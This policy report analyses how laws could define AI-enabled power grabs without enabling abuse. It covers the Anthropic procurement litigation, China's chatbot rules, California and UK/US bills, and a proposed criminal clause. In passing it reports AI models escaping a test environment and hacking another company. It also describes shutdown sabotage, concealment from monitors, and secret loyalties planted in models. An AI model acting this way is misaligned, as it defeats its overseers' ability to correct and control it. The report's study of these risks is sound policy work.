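The department has a reasonable case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the California decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Forethought warns of a related risk, that a company could secretly make a military model loyal to itself. An army should worry about that, and even the California judge accepted that the department could choose another supplier. But a law against AI-enabled power grabs would give officials another respectable reason to apply a label like this one,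 even if they had no evidence of a hidden loyalty.

Anthropic sued on 9 March and won its first order 17 days later, which was fast by Strasbourg's standards. But the company did not see the material behind the designation until after it had sued. The California judge thought an earlier exchange could have cleared up the department's mistake about how Claude works. The D.C. Circuit considered any error in the notice harmless, because Anthropic had later responded and Hegseth had still refused to change his mind. Under that reasoning, an official could make any error in the notice harmless by refusing to change his mind after hearing the response.

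Whether a legal challenge suspended the government's action depended on the court. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under section 4713. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a conflict. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the result was that Anthropic lost Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

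On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it.

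### Does wording matter if courts are captured?

The Anthropic rulings allow an unusually direct comparison because the same official labelled the same company under two statutes in the same week. The narrower statute protected the company and the broader one did not. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower definition, which suggests the wording mattered. But the two courts also disagreed about why the government had acted, although both applied the First Amendment to largely the same events. The California case covered more of the government's actions, which may explain part of that disagreement, and differences between the judges probably explain the rest.

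Neither court was under government control, however. Some people think that a law's wording matters less once a government controls its judges, and Kavala's case is good evidence for this view. The Turkish offence of overthrowing the government expressly requires force and violence, the element that protected defendants best in other countries. The European Court of Human Rights found nothing that reasonably linked him to either, and a Turkish court still gave him a life sentence. Georgia's enforcement agency similarly ignored the requirement of foreign direction in a law copied from the United States.

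One argument for precise laws is that they still slow a government down. Russia's parliament took ten years and several amendments to remove the foreign money requirement from its definition of a foreign agent. Each amendment was public and gave people some warning of who might be next. The delay did little to help Russian organisations, because nobody could use it to stop the government. In Poland, a delay of only a few months was enough because the opposition could still win an election.

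A precisely worded law can also help lower courts, which governments often control less tightly than the highest courts. The judges who acquitted Kavala in 2020 could point to the lack of evidence for what the offence required, but the law's wording could not protect them afterwards. Turkey's judicial council authorised an investigation of them the next day, and an appeal court later overturned the acquittal.

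Finally, clear limits make violations easier to see. The US government conceded in court that no statute allowed Hegseth to order contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. With a vaguer law, its lawyers could have defended the order. A visible violation gives foreign governments, voters and later judges something definite to act on, although it does not free anybody by itself.

Governments also rarely capture the courts completely. Even in Turkey, judges ordered Demirtaş's release and acquitted Kavala. A law's wording probably matters most in countries like Turkey, where some judges would apply the law honestly if the text gave them grounds. It matters less where every judge can safely ignore the text, and there it is more useful for a drafter to consider what powers the law creates.

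Poland's amendments, for example, did little to clarify "Russian influence", but they took away the commission's power to ban people, so its verdict on Tusk had no legal effect. The drawback is that the commission could not have removed a real Russian agent from office either.

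## Power and subversion clauses in AI rules and bills

Some AI rules and proposals already contain wording relevant to the seizure of power. China's rules on chatbots prohibit content that incites subversion, and proposals from California, the UK and the US Congress in 2026 mention democratic integrity, concentration of power or the disempowerment of humanity.

To see how each text could go wrong, we can ask what a government could do to weaken its opponents without breaking the law as written. This generously assumes that the government would obey the law. Georgia's officials ignored the part of their law that required foreign direction.

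### China's list of forbidden answers

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since 15 August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 prohibits content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image, or undermines social stability. The prohibition covers people who use a chatbot as well as companies that provide one. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, is the main enforcer.

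The measures do not define subversion, and engineers can't train a model to avoid something nobody has described. In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee filled the gap with a technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. It lists 31 risks, starting with incitement to subvert state power, and sets tests for them. A company has to:

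1. reject any source of training data if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful, then check at least 4,000 items of the remaining data by hand and find at least 96% acceptable;
2. keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords;
3. write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and get acceptable answers to at least 90%;
4. write 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, then show on a sample of each that it refuses at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second.

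The questions a model should answer cover topics such as China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company can't pass by making its model decline every political question. A national standard that takes the same approach took effect in November 2025.

A company must also submit a security assessment and register with the regulator if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, as most popular chatbots presumably could.

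It is easy to see how a government could use the standard against its critics, because suppressing criticism is close to the standard's official purpose, but the method is new. In a criminal trial for inciting subversion, prosecutors must at least show that a person said something and meant something by it. Under the standard, a company's staff decide what counts as subversive when they write the test questions, and they have good reason to include anything that might annoy the regulator. A Hong Kong court found incitement in the slogan "end one-party rule", so a cautious company would probably train its model to avoid the slogan too.

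Users affected by the measures may never know it. Someone who gets no answer about a protest hasn't been accused of anything and has no decision to appeal. If a company discovers someone using its service for illegal activity, the measures require it to warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep records and report to the authorities. The measures have no appeal procedure of their own. A company can sue the regulator under general administrative law, but Chinese courts are under the Communist Party's leadership.

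### California's two political harms

The nearest thing to a harm category for power grabs is in Oldham's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026), a proposed ballot initiative. Alexander Oldham, its proponent, filed the amended text with California's Attorney General in January 2026 as initiative 25-0034. It would make large AI companies with substantial research operations in California assess and mitigate five kinds of harm. Three are job losses, safety risks and loss of human control. The other two are political:

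- **Democratic Integrity:** "Manipulation of elections, public discourse, or governmental decision-making" through AI-generated content, targeted persuasion or coordinated inauthentic behaviour.
- **Concentration of Power:** "Excessive concentration of economic, informational, or political power" that undermines competition, accountability and distributed decision-making.

Both descriptions fit much of ordinary politics. A campaign that uses a chatbot to write a different leaflet for each group of voters is practising targeted persuasion, and people will disagree about whether it is manipulating anyone. "Excessive" is also hard to define. Officials might find too much informational power in an AI company that owns a social network critical of the governor, but see no problem with one that owns a friendly network.

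A new commission would make these judgements. The governor would appoint three of its seven members, subject to confirmation by the state senate, the attorney general would appoint two, and legislative leaders would appoint two. The governor and attorney general would together appoint a majority of five. California elects them separately, so no one person would control that majority, but both have come from the same party since 2011.

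Commissioners would serve staggered six-year terms, and nobody could remove them without cause. This protects them, but one of the permitted causes is "bias favoring regulated entities". A governor's allies could make that accusation against any commissioner who regularly sided with companies.

The commission would also define "catastrophic harm", which is one of the grounds for its emergency orders. Oldham provides a narrow interim definition and instructions for a broader permanent one. They differ most on democratic institutions:

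| | Interim definition | Permanent definition |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | California's election systems | Institutions such as elections, legislative processes, judicial proceedings and regulatory agencies |
| What has to happen to them | Compromise that affects vote counting, voter registration or certification | "Manipulation, incapacitation, corruption of information" |
| Link to AI | AI activity directly caused it, or is imminently likely to | For the commission to set |

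The interim definition is nearly as objective as the count of deaths and dollars in California's existing AI law. Officials from rival parties could examine a voter roll and agree that someone had altered it, but they would find it much harder to agree that someone had manipulated a legislative process, since lobbyists try to influence legislators every day.

The commission is itself a regulatory agency. Suppose an AI company opposes a new rule and uses its own model to help thousands of customers write objections. The commission could call this manipulation of a regulatory agency. It might be right if the customers were invented, but the commission would be judging a campaign against its own rule.

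Oldham's safeguards are better than those in most of the laws that governments have abused:

- An emergency order takes effect at once but expires after 14 days. The commission can extend it for up to 60 days only after hearing evidence and publishing written findings.
- A company that challenges an emergency order can get a first court hearing within 72 hours.
- If a company says that its duty to mitigate a harm is disproportionate, the court considers the question *de novo*, meaning afresh, without deferring to the commission.
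- The commission can't delay new capabilities at every company at once. It can delay one company only if a competitor has shown that better precautions are feasible, and for no more than 180 days.

A hearing within 72 hours would have made a big difference to the Russian organisations that waited nine years for a ruling from the European Court of Human Rights. But courts would decide afresh only whether mitigation duties are proportionate. They would review the commission's definition of catastrophic harm for abuse of discretion, a more lenient test, unless the complaint was that the definition failed to give fair notice.

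A free speech clause also limits the Democratic Integrity category to deception and fake coordination connected with elections, and it subjects any order that restricts protected speech by its content to the strictest form of judicial review. This fixes much of the problem with the loose wording about "public discourse". The Concentration of Power category has no similar clause.

Two features of the act look worrying given the older record. First, the legislature would need another public vote to narrow the act's coverage or reduce the commission's authority, so it could not act as quickly as Poland's parliament did when it took powers away from its own commission. Second, the duties apply only to AI companies, so a governor who used AI to become hard to remove would have no duty under the act to stop, even though the governor would be concentrating political power.

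Oldham's initiative needed signatures from 546,651 registered voters to qualify for the 2026 ballot. Whether it qualified is unconfirmed.

### Superintelligence as a threat to governments

Two bills in the UK and the US would ban artificial superintelligence, which roughly means AI that greatly surpasses people. Both define it partly by what it could do to those in power.

The campaign group ControlAI wrote the British bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Under the draft text, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a system counts as superintelligent if it could seriously damage the UK's security by being able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain public bodies (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police).

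That list omits Parliament and the courts. A system powerful enough to paralyse Parliament could probably paralyse the police as well, so the omission may make little practical difference. But as written, the definition protects the executive from AI and offers no protection when the executive is the one using it. Hong Kong's Article 22 similarly favours the bodies that already hold power.

ControlAI partly makes up for this with a short clause applying the bans to the Crown, meaning the government itself, so a prime minister could not lawfully order a ministry to build such a system. However, the home secretary enforces the bans and would have to investigate colleagues.

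The American bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. A system can meet its definition of superintelligence in either of two ways, and reaching human level across a broad range of tasks can be enough. Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes the other way as being capable of disempowering humanity, for instance by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes it as the capacity to overthrow human governments. Later that month, Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reported that the definition in the bill text covers a system able to destroy or disempower humanity.

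It would be safer for the wording to cover only "overthrowing" a government, and not "undermining" one. Overthrowing has a fairly definite meaning, but critics undermine governments all the time, and a model that helps journalists analyse leaked documents might do so very effectively. A court could read "undermining" narrowly, in light of "overthrowing", but judges in Hong Kong and Washington have rejected that kind of reading.

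### Why a capability is safer than an actor

A law can define the danger by who someone is, as Russia's register of foreign agents does, or by what a machine can do. The second approach has advantages when the enforcer may be hostile.

Testing what a model can do avoids much of the argument over legitimacy. Officials need a view of what a politician is entitled to do before they can decide whether the politician is subverting the state. But they can test whether a model can break into a police network by letting it try on a copy, and the score would not depend on how the company's owner votes.

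A capability definition also makes it harder to punish people for their associations. When a Russian court declared Navalny's organisations extremist, their donors and former staff lost the right to stand for election. A finding that a model is dangerous does not establish anything about its users' opinions, so a government would need a further legal step to punish those users.

A regulator can also look for a dangerous capability before anybody uses it, whereas a criminal charge that requires violence may come too late.

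The only direct proof that an AI system can overthrow a government is that it does so, and a regulator can't wait for that. ControlAI's draft therefore relies on "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. The draft treats intentional work on a material improvement in any of these skills as helping to develop superintelligence, and makes it a crime punishable by up to life in prison.

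These substitutes give discretion back to officials. The home secretary could add further skills to the list with Parliament's approval. Officials would also have to decide when an improvement is "material", which the draft defines as an increase that a qualified expert would consider meaningful. The American bill has its own list of warning signs. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to modify the system's own functions and to deceive humans. The deception criterion, read literally, is broad enough to cover a chatbot that can bluff at poker.

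A neutral definition protects less against abuse when it covers nearly every leading model. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged that their AI has hacked into other companies' systems. If every leading developer has a model with a forbidden skill, an official can investigate whichever company has annoyed the government and truthfully say that its model failed the test. Officials can abuse a clear tax law in the same way, by enforcing it selectively.

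Manipulation is the skill with the clearest political use. ControlAI defines it as the ability to get people, without real human direction, to do things that would foreseeably cause serious harm or be contrary to public safety, public health or national security. A government could try to apply this definition to a model that persuades people to join a banned march. The draft addresses this with a clause that excludes from the relevant "actions" any expression, opinion or other conduct protected by Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The clause would be stronger if it also mentioned Article 11, which protects peaceful assembly.

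A capability definition would also miss some power grabs. A president who replaces civil servants with AI might need only a large number of ordinary models that follow instructions, not a system that could overthrow a government.

### What the enforcers could do

ControlAI's draft gives the home secretary two ways to stop work at an AI company. One is a suspension notice, which requires a reasonable belief that the company has broken the law or is likely to, and that continuing the work creates a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. The suspension lasts for the period stated in the notice, and the draft sets no maximum.

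An emergency direction doesn't require a breach. The home secretary needs a reasonable belief that a precursor skill has reached or is approaching a level that poses a material risk to national security, and that the direction is necessary. The direction lasts up to six months, and the home secretary can renew it repeatedly after reviewing it and giving Parliament a statement of reasons. Parliament has no vote.

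The draft requires the home secretary to consider whether a less restrictive measure would be adequate and to specify the evidence behind an emergency direction. These duties would help a company in court. But the draft has no appeal procedure, so the company would have to seek ordinary judicial review, which does not automatically suspend the measure.

The company might also struggle to contest the evidence. Inspectors may test a model without letting the company watch or record the test, and may forbid it to keep detailed results. Secrecy is useful because a company that knows the questions can train its model to pass, but it would also let a hostile home secretary announce that a model had failed without anyone outside the government being able to check. An independent laboratory, or a judge with access to the full results, could protect the company while keeping the test secret.

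The draft also lets the home secretary designate suppliers of computing power, who must then keep records of their customers and what each one uses the service for. The home secretary needs only to give notice with reasons to designate a supplier, but removing one from the register requires a vote in Parliament.

Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill as a private member's bill, a kind that rarely becomes law. He presented it in September 2026. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government would not back the bill but was exploring narrower measures on national security risks. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), more than 70 members of both houses then asked for the government's support, and the government replied that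 a ban was not the right approach.

The American ban would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Stan, work on advanced AI would stop immediately until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The bill's summary defines advanced AI as any system trained with at least 10^25 operations, a level leading models had reached by 2023. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

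A hostile president would choose the department's head, subject to Senate confirmation, and could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. Once charters were available, the department could quickly approve a friendly company's application while repeatedly asking a critic for more documents. The department would have an expert advisory board but would not have to follow its advice.

The penalties make each decision more threatening. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution, for companies. Their summary contains no special appeals procedure, so companies would probably rely on the general federal law that lets courts review agency decisions. It is also unclear whether "no person or entity" includes the government's own agencies. American courts usually presume that the word "person" in a statute does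 not include the federal government, so a drafter who wants to bind the government should say so expressly, as ControlAI did.

Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September 2026. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

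### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act is a more modest American bill with support from both parties. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026, two days after news that two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill does not mention subversion or power, but it would give an official the power to switch off an AI system that other people rely on.

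Under the text of Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the secretary of homeland security would give the order, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency and after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Consulting them does not mean needing their agreement. The secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

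- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- control is lost, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

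These are mostly events that an investigator can look for in a system's records, and a past event is a better trigger than a predicted one. The bill might help against a power grab if a model with a secret loyalty hid that loyalty from monitoring. But a model that openly helped its operator seize power would be doing what the operator intended, so the case would not meet the definition of lost control.

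The bill might treat a model's refusal to help with a power grab as a loss of control. One of its examples of losing control is a system that behaves contrary to its developer's or operator's instruction in a "high-stakes context". Suppose an army uses a model to run its communications and a president orders it to cut off the legislature. If the model refuses, the secretary could call the refusal a loss of control and order the developer to shut the model down or restrict it. The developer could reply that it had trained the model to refuse such orders, so the refusal was intended. The bill does not specify whose intention counts when the developer and the operator disagree, as they did in Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department.

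The other, smaller opening for abuse is the secretary's power, after a covered incident, to order a company to suspend an "account, user, or use pattern" that the secretary considers a risk. A risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service is enough, even without a risk of another incident. An opposition campaign that sends messages in bulk may well break those terms.

The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and an order that cut off an unrelated campaign should fail that test. But only the company may use the bill's appeal procedure, and a company facing fines of up to $20 million a day may not want to contest the order for one customer.

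The procedure for a company that does want to fight works like this:

1. Within 48 hours, it may ask the secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force.
2. The secretary has five days to answer. No answer counts as a refusal.
3. Within 60 days of the order, the company may ask the D.C. Circuit to review it.

The bill sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for orders. The judges could suspend an order while they reviewed it, but the same court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation. Oldham's 14-day limit would fit well here, since an official who has stopped a dangerous system should be able to show a judge some evidence within two weeks. The secretary must also report each order to Congress, which would at least make misuse harder to hide.

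The bill, H.R. 9917, is in committee, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) reports that in August Lieu called on Congress to pass it before the end of the year.

British politicians have been considering a similar power. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a proposal by Sobel to let a minister order data centres to shut down as a last resort in an AI emergency. A data centre may also host newspapers, charities and political parties, so shutting it down would be a cruder measure than stopping one model. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists a "power to stop" among the gaps in British AI regulation.

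### The five texts compared

| | Enforcer | Trigger | Review | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | Cyberspace Administration, with other ministries | Content that incites subversion, among other things | General administrative law; courts under party leadership | In force since August 2023 |
| California initiative 25-0034 | Commission of seven, five chosen by the governor and attorney general | Inadequate mitigation of a listed harm; for emergency orders, danger of catastrophic harm, imminent loss of control or evasion of safety controls | First hearing within 72 hours for emergency orders; fresh review of whether mitigation duties are proportionate | Filed January 2026; ballot qualification unconfirmed |
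| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (ControlAI draft) | Home secretary | Reasonable belief in a likely breach that risks contributing to superintelligence, or in a dangerous precursor skill | No appeal clause; ordinary judicial review | Private member's bill, September 2026; government won't support it |
| US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Human-level or greater ability, or capacity to disempower humanity; 10^25 operations for the pause | No special procedure in the sponsors' summary | Unveiled September 2026; long odds |
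| US AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | Finding that a covered incident has occurred | Reconsideration without suspension, then the D.C. Circuit | In committee |

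## Drafting a category for AI-enabled power grabs

None of the AI rules and bills described so far makes it an offence to seize power with AI. Neither does the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states that would make developers pay for catastrophes even if they were not at fault. The bill counts 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, a billion dollars of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure as a catastrophe. It might therefore cover a coup that blacked out a city, but not one that stayed below all of these thresholds.

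A legislature could draft such an offence using safeguards that worked elsewhere. The clause below is an illustration written for this report, and nobody has proposed it as law.

### An illustrative clause

1. It is an offence to do any of these things, or attempt to, without legal authority:
   - stop or falsify the count in a public election, or the certification of its result;
   - use force, threats, detention or a cyberattack to stop a legislature or court from meeting or deciding;
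   - take command of armed forces, police or the computer systems of a public authority;
   - secretly make an AI system for the armed forces, the police or an election authority serve someone beyond that person's lawful control over it.
2. An AI system must have done work for the act that would otherwise have needed at least 20 more people. Advice, research and drafting do not count. The fourth act needs no further contribution from AI.
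3. The defendant's purpose must have been to gain or keep public power, for themselves or someone else, that the law did not give them. A person who reasonably believed the act was lawful did not have this purpose.
4. Prosecutors must prove an outward deed by each defendant that, in its setting, shows the defendant carrying out, attempting or knowingly helping with a listed act. Ordering a person or an AI system to carry out the act is a deed. Holding an opinion or knowing a suspect is not.
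5. Speech (other than such an order), journalism, campaigning, litigation, peaceful assembly, strikes, standing for office and votes in a legislature are not offences under this clause, whatever the motive and whether or not AI helped. Nor is a supplier's open refusal to provide an AI system or allow a particular use.
6. The clause applies to everyone who holds public office, including the head of state. A decree or declaration of emergency gives the person who issued it no authority for a listed act unless the legislature or a court has approved it.

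### What each part guards against

The list of acts is closed so that judges cannot add to it. In Hong Kong, the words "other unlawful means" let judges treat a planned budget veto as subversion. Each act is also an event that an investigator can confirm. Armenian judges could not work out what it meant to eliminate a constitutional norm, but officials from rival parties could agree that a vote count had stopped.

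Unlike Brazil's two offences, the clause doesn't require violence or a serious threat, because a secret loyalty in a military model could make a coup unstoppable before anyone threatened force. Existing criminal law is also least likely to cover this fourth act. Forethought lists inserting secret loyalties among the steps that may not be technically illegal and need a separate prohibition.

The test for AI's contribution counts people because a leader who needs 20 more helpers has 20 more chances of meeting someone who refuses or informs. The number is arbitrary, and expert witnesses would argue about it, but without some threshold a prosecutor could bring an ordinary protest under an AI law because the organisers had used a chatbot. Even when the test is met, the prosecutor should still have to prove the act itself. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how civilian governments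 could lose control of AI infrastructure, notes that AI systems can contribute to a coup but that coordination among them does not make an event a coup.

The intent requirement responds to the Hong Kong ruling that anyone who means to interfere seriously with the government's work thereby means to subvert it. It also gives a defence to someone who reasonably believed they were acting lawfully, such as a person in the position of Jeanine Áñez, who became Bolivia's interim president with the constitutional court's endorsement. Yoon Suk Yeol would have had more trouble showing that he reasonably believed he could send soldiers to keep legislators out of South Korea's National Assembly.

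Paragraph 4 follows *Cramer* in requiring a deed that itself reveals the crime. It treats orders as deeds because leaders usually act through other people, and because a future leader might only have to type an instruction to an AI system. If orders counted as speech, the exclusion clause would protect the person most responsible.

Brazil's exclusion clause covers demonstrations "with social purposes", so a judge has to decide which purposes count as social. The words "whatever the motive" remove that question. American legislators have another reason to include an exclusion. Curl and Rozenshtein report that federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii because laws that broad could discourage parody and satire.

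Paragraph 6 deals with incumbents, whom Hong Kong's Article 22 mainly protects. Without the second sentence of paragraph 6, a president could stop a vote count by decree and then cite that decree as legal authority.

### Procedure

Turkey's offence of overthrowing the government requires force and violence, but a Turkish court still convicted Osman Kavala of it. A well-worded law therefore also needs rules about who can use it and when.

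One party should not be able to choose the enforcer alone. Under Oldham's California initiative, two officials from the same party could choose most of the commissioners. (Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* lists the initiative as not on the November 2026 ballot.) A legislature could instead require the largest opposition party to approve a special prosecutor. The opposition might then block every candidate, so the law would need a fallback, such as letting senior judges choose after 60 days.

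A judge should approve any search, arrest or asset freeze in advance. An appeal should not suspend every measure, because a suspect could delete records while a search is on hold. Investigators should be able to copy and preserve records as soon as a judge agrees, but asset freezes and orders to stop work should wait until a court has heard any challenge. The exception is an attack in progress, for which Oldham's emergency orders are a reasonable model because they expire quickly and a court can hear a challenge within days.

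The enforcer should publish its reasons. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on the distribution of power among states, companies, citizens and AI, recommends mandatory public reporting whenever a state acts with AI, and review boards that can revoke permission. Georgian officials have left many inquiries unfinished, so an enforcer investigating a power grab should also have to charge the suspect or close the case within a year.

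Two of the protections are meant to prevent what Russia did to Alexei Navalny's supporters. The first is that nobody should be penalized for having worked for, donated to or defended an accused person. The second is that nobody should lose the right to stand for election before their own conviction is final. This second rule has a serious drawback, since someone who did try to seize power could win office while an appeal was pending. But without it, an incumbent could remove a rival from the ballot just by bringing charges.

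The last safeguard is an expiry date. America's Sedition Act of 1798 expired on the last day of the president's term, so the next administration could not use it against his party. A better rule would bring the offence into force only after the next general election and end it a year after the following one, unless the new legislature renews it. Legislators would then vote on the offence without knowing who would enforce it.

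Expiry has drawbacks too. Dangerous AI capabilities could arrive before the law takes effect, and an incumbent planning a power grab could let it lapse. Acts committed while the law was in force should therefore remain punishable after it expires.

### Five test cases

The clause doesn't cover an opposition party that uses AI to write a different message for every voter, however persuasive the messages are, because campaigning is not on the list and paragraph 5 excludes it. Nor does it cover deceptive material, such as the AI-generated images that Donald Trump's 2024 campaign circulated of Kamala Harris at a communist rally. Ordinary election law can deal with lies about where to vote. Excluding campaigning will be a mistake if AI becomes so persuasive that whoever controls the best model wins every election. The clause also fails to cover a party whose AI files so many legal challenges that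 officials cannot finish the count, because it excludes litigation.

Legislators who use AI to plan how to veto every budget until the head of government resigns would commit no offence under the clause, because their votes are protected whatever their motive and the AI has only given advice. Legislators need this protection outside Hong Kong as well. According to Tech Policy Press' *Defining Moral Reasoning as Supply Chain Risk Threatens America's AI Advantage*, the US executive tried to indict six Democratic lawmakers over a video about soldiers' obligation to disobey illegal orders. The clause could protect too much if legislators paralyse the budget to help a general who is planning a coup. Prosecutors could charge the general, but not the legislators unless they also helped in some way other than by voting or speaking.

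Refusing a government contract, as Anthropic did, is not an offence either, because the company refused openly and a refusal does not put anyone in command of the army. The model's design is the difficult part. In the D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Defense Department, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that the model would not perform certain functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Under the fourth act, the government would have to show that a secret change made the model serve someone beyond their lawful control, which a model does not do by merely refusing an order.

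A narrow criminal clause would not have spared Anthropic the supply-risk designation, which came under procurement law. Anthropic argues that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A narrow clause can't prevent such punishment if the government can use a broader statute instead. The clause may also be too lenient towards a supplier that openly withdraws its model during a war, though a contract could require notice and a handover period.

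The clause is weakest when a president replaces officials with AI that is loyal to him. He usually has legal authority over his own departments, so he would usually not be taking command of anything unlawfully. The second act would apply if he used the AI to shut down a court, and the third if he put it in charge of an independent election commission. Before doing either, he could automate prosecutions, tax audits and the police without committing this offence. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) predicts that AI will "come for the federal workforce" sooner or later, under this administration or another. A law that did not cover this would miss one of the most likely routes to an AI-enabled power grab.

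A developer who hides a loyalty in a military model commits the fourth act, even if nobody activates it. This is hard to prove. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper, reports that people can already train open-weight models to have loyalties that auditors miss if they can only question the model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which auditors found a planted goal only when they had access to the model's weights and training data.

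False positives are also possible. The position paper mentions a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That could be a planted loyalty or an accident of training. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that it may be hard to distinguish a model's loyalty to someone from its ordinary knowledge about them. A court would therefore need evidence of who changed the model and why. Forethought's security proposals would help provide it by logging what researchers and AI systems did during development and storing a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places, so that later tampering can be detected.

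### How many accusations would be true?

Even a fairly accurate legal system will convict mostly innocent people if real power grabs are rare and accusations are common. Forethought reports more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. If there were about 140 countries in a typical year, that is an average of one coup per country every 43 years. The figure leaves out failed attempts, and coups have been rarer in mature democracies.

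There is no comparable count of accusations, so the numbers below are invented. They assume that 20 real attempts occur in 1,000 country-years and that every attempt leads to an accusation.

| | Broad offence | Narrow offence |
|---|---|---|
| Real attempts | 20 | 20 |
| False accusations | 5,000 (five per country each year) | 500 (one every two years) |
| Share of the guilty whom courts convict | 80% | 60% |
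| Share of the falsely accused whom courts convict | 5% | 1% |
| Guilty people convicted | 16 | 12 |
| Innocent people convicted | 250 | 5 |
| Share of convictions that are correct | 6% | 71% |

The last row is the number of guilty people convicted divided by all convictions, which is 16 out of 266 for the broad offence and 12 out of 17 for the narrow one. In this example, narrowing the offence lets four more guilty people go free and spares 245 innocent people from conviction. Even under the narrow offence, only 20 of the 520 accusations, or about 4%, are true, so nobody should lose a bank account or a place on the ballot because of an accusation alone.

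The calculation treats wrongful convictions as random mistakes, but an incumbent who controls the courts can choose whom they convict. If courts convicted half of the people falsely accused under the narrow offence, the share of convictions that were correct would fall from 71% to less than 5%. Narrow wording would then achieve very little, so the rules on appointing prosecutors and getting a judge's approval matter at least as much as the wording.

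A successful AI-enabled power grab might last indefinitely, but that is a weak argument for accepting many wrongful convictions to prevent one. It has the same weakness as the similar argument that the US Supreme Court accepted in *Dennis*. Wrongful convictions can also help the incumbent to seize power, if the innocent defendants are opposition leaders.

### Three positions

The case against such an offence starts with the fact that most coups are already crimes. South Korea and Brazil convicted former presidents under laws that do not mention AI. A new offence would do little against a leader who succeeded, since he would control the prosecutors, but every incumbent could use it to justify searches and arrests. Careful drafting might not last either, because legislatures can widen a law or pass another one. Russia's parliament kept widening its definition of a foreign agent for ten years,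 and an American Congress that could not redefine treason passed a sedition law instead. Once a country has a crime of seizing power with AI, adding "or undermining public institutions" would look like a minor amendment.

People who want a narrow offence can accept much of this. Even if the offence wouldn't deter a determined president, it could influence the people whose help he needs. An engineer ordered to hide a loyalty in a model would have a clear reason to refuse and a specific crime to report. A colonel would know that the next government might prosecute him.

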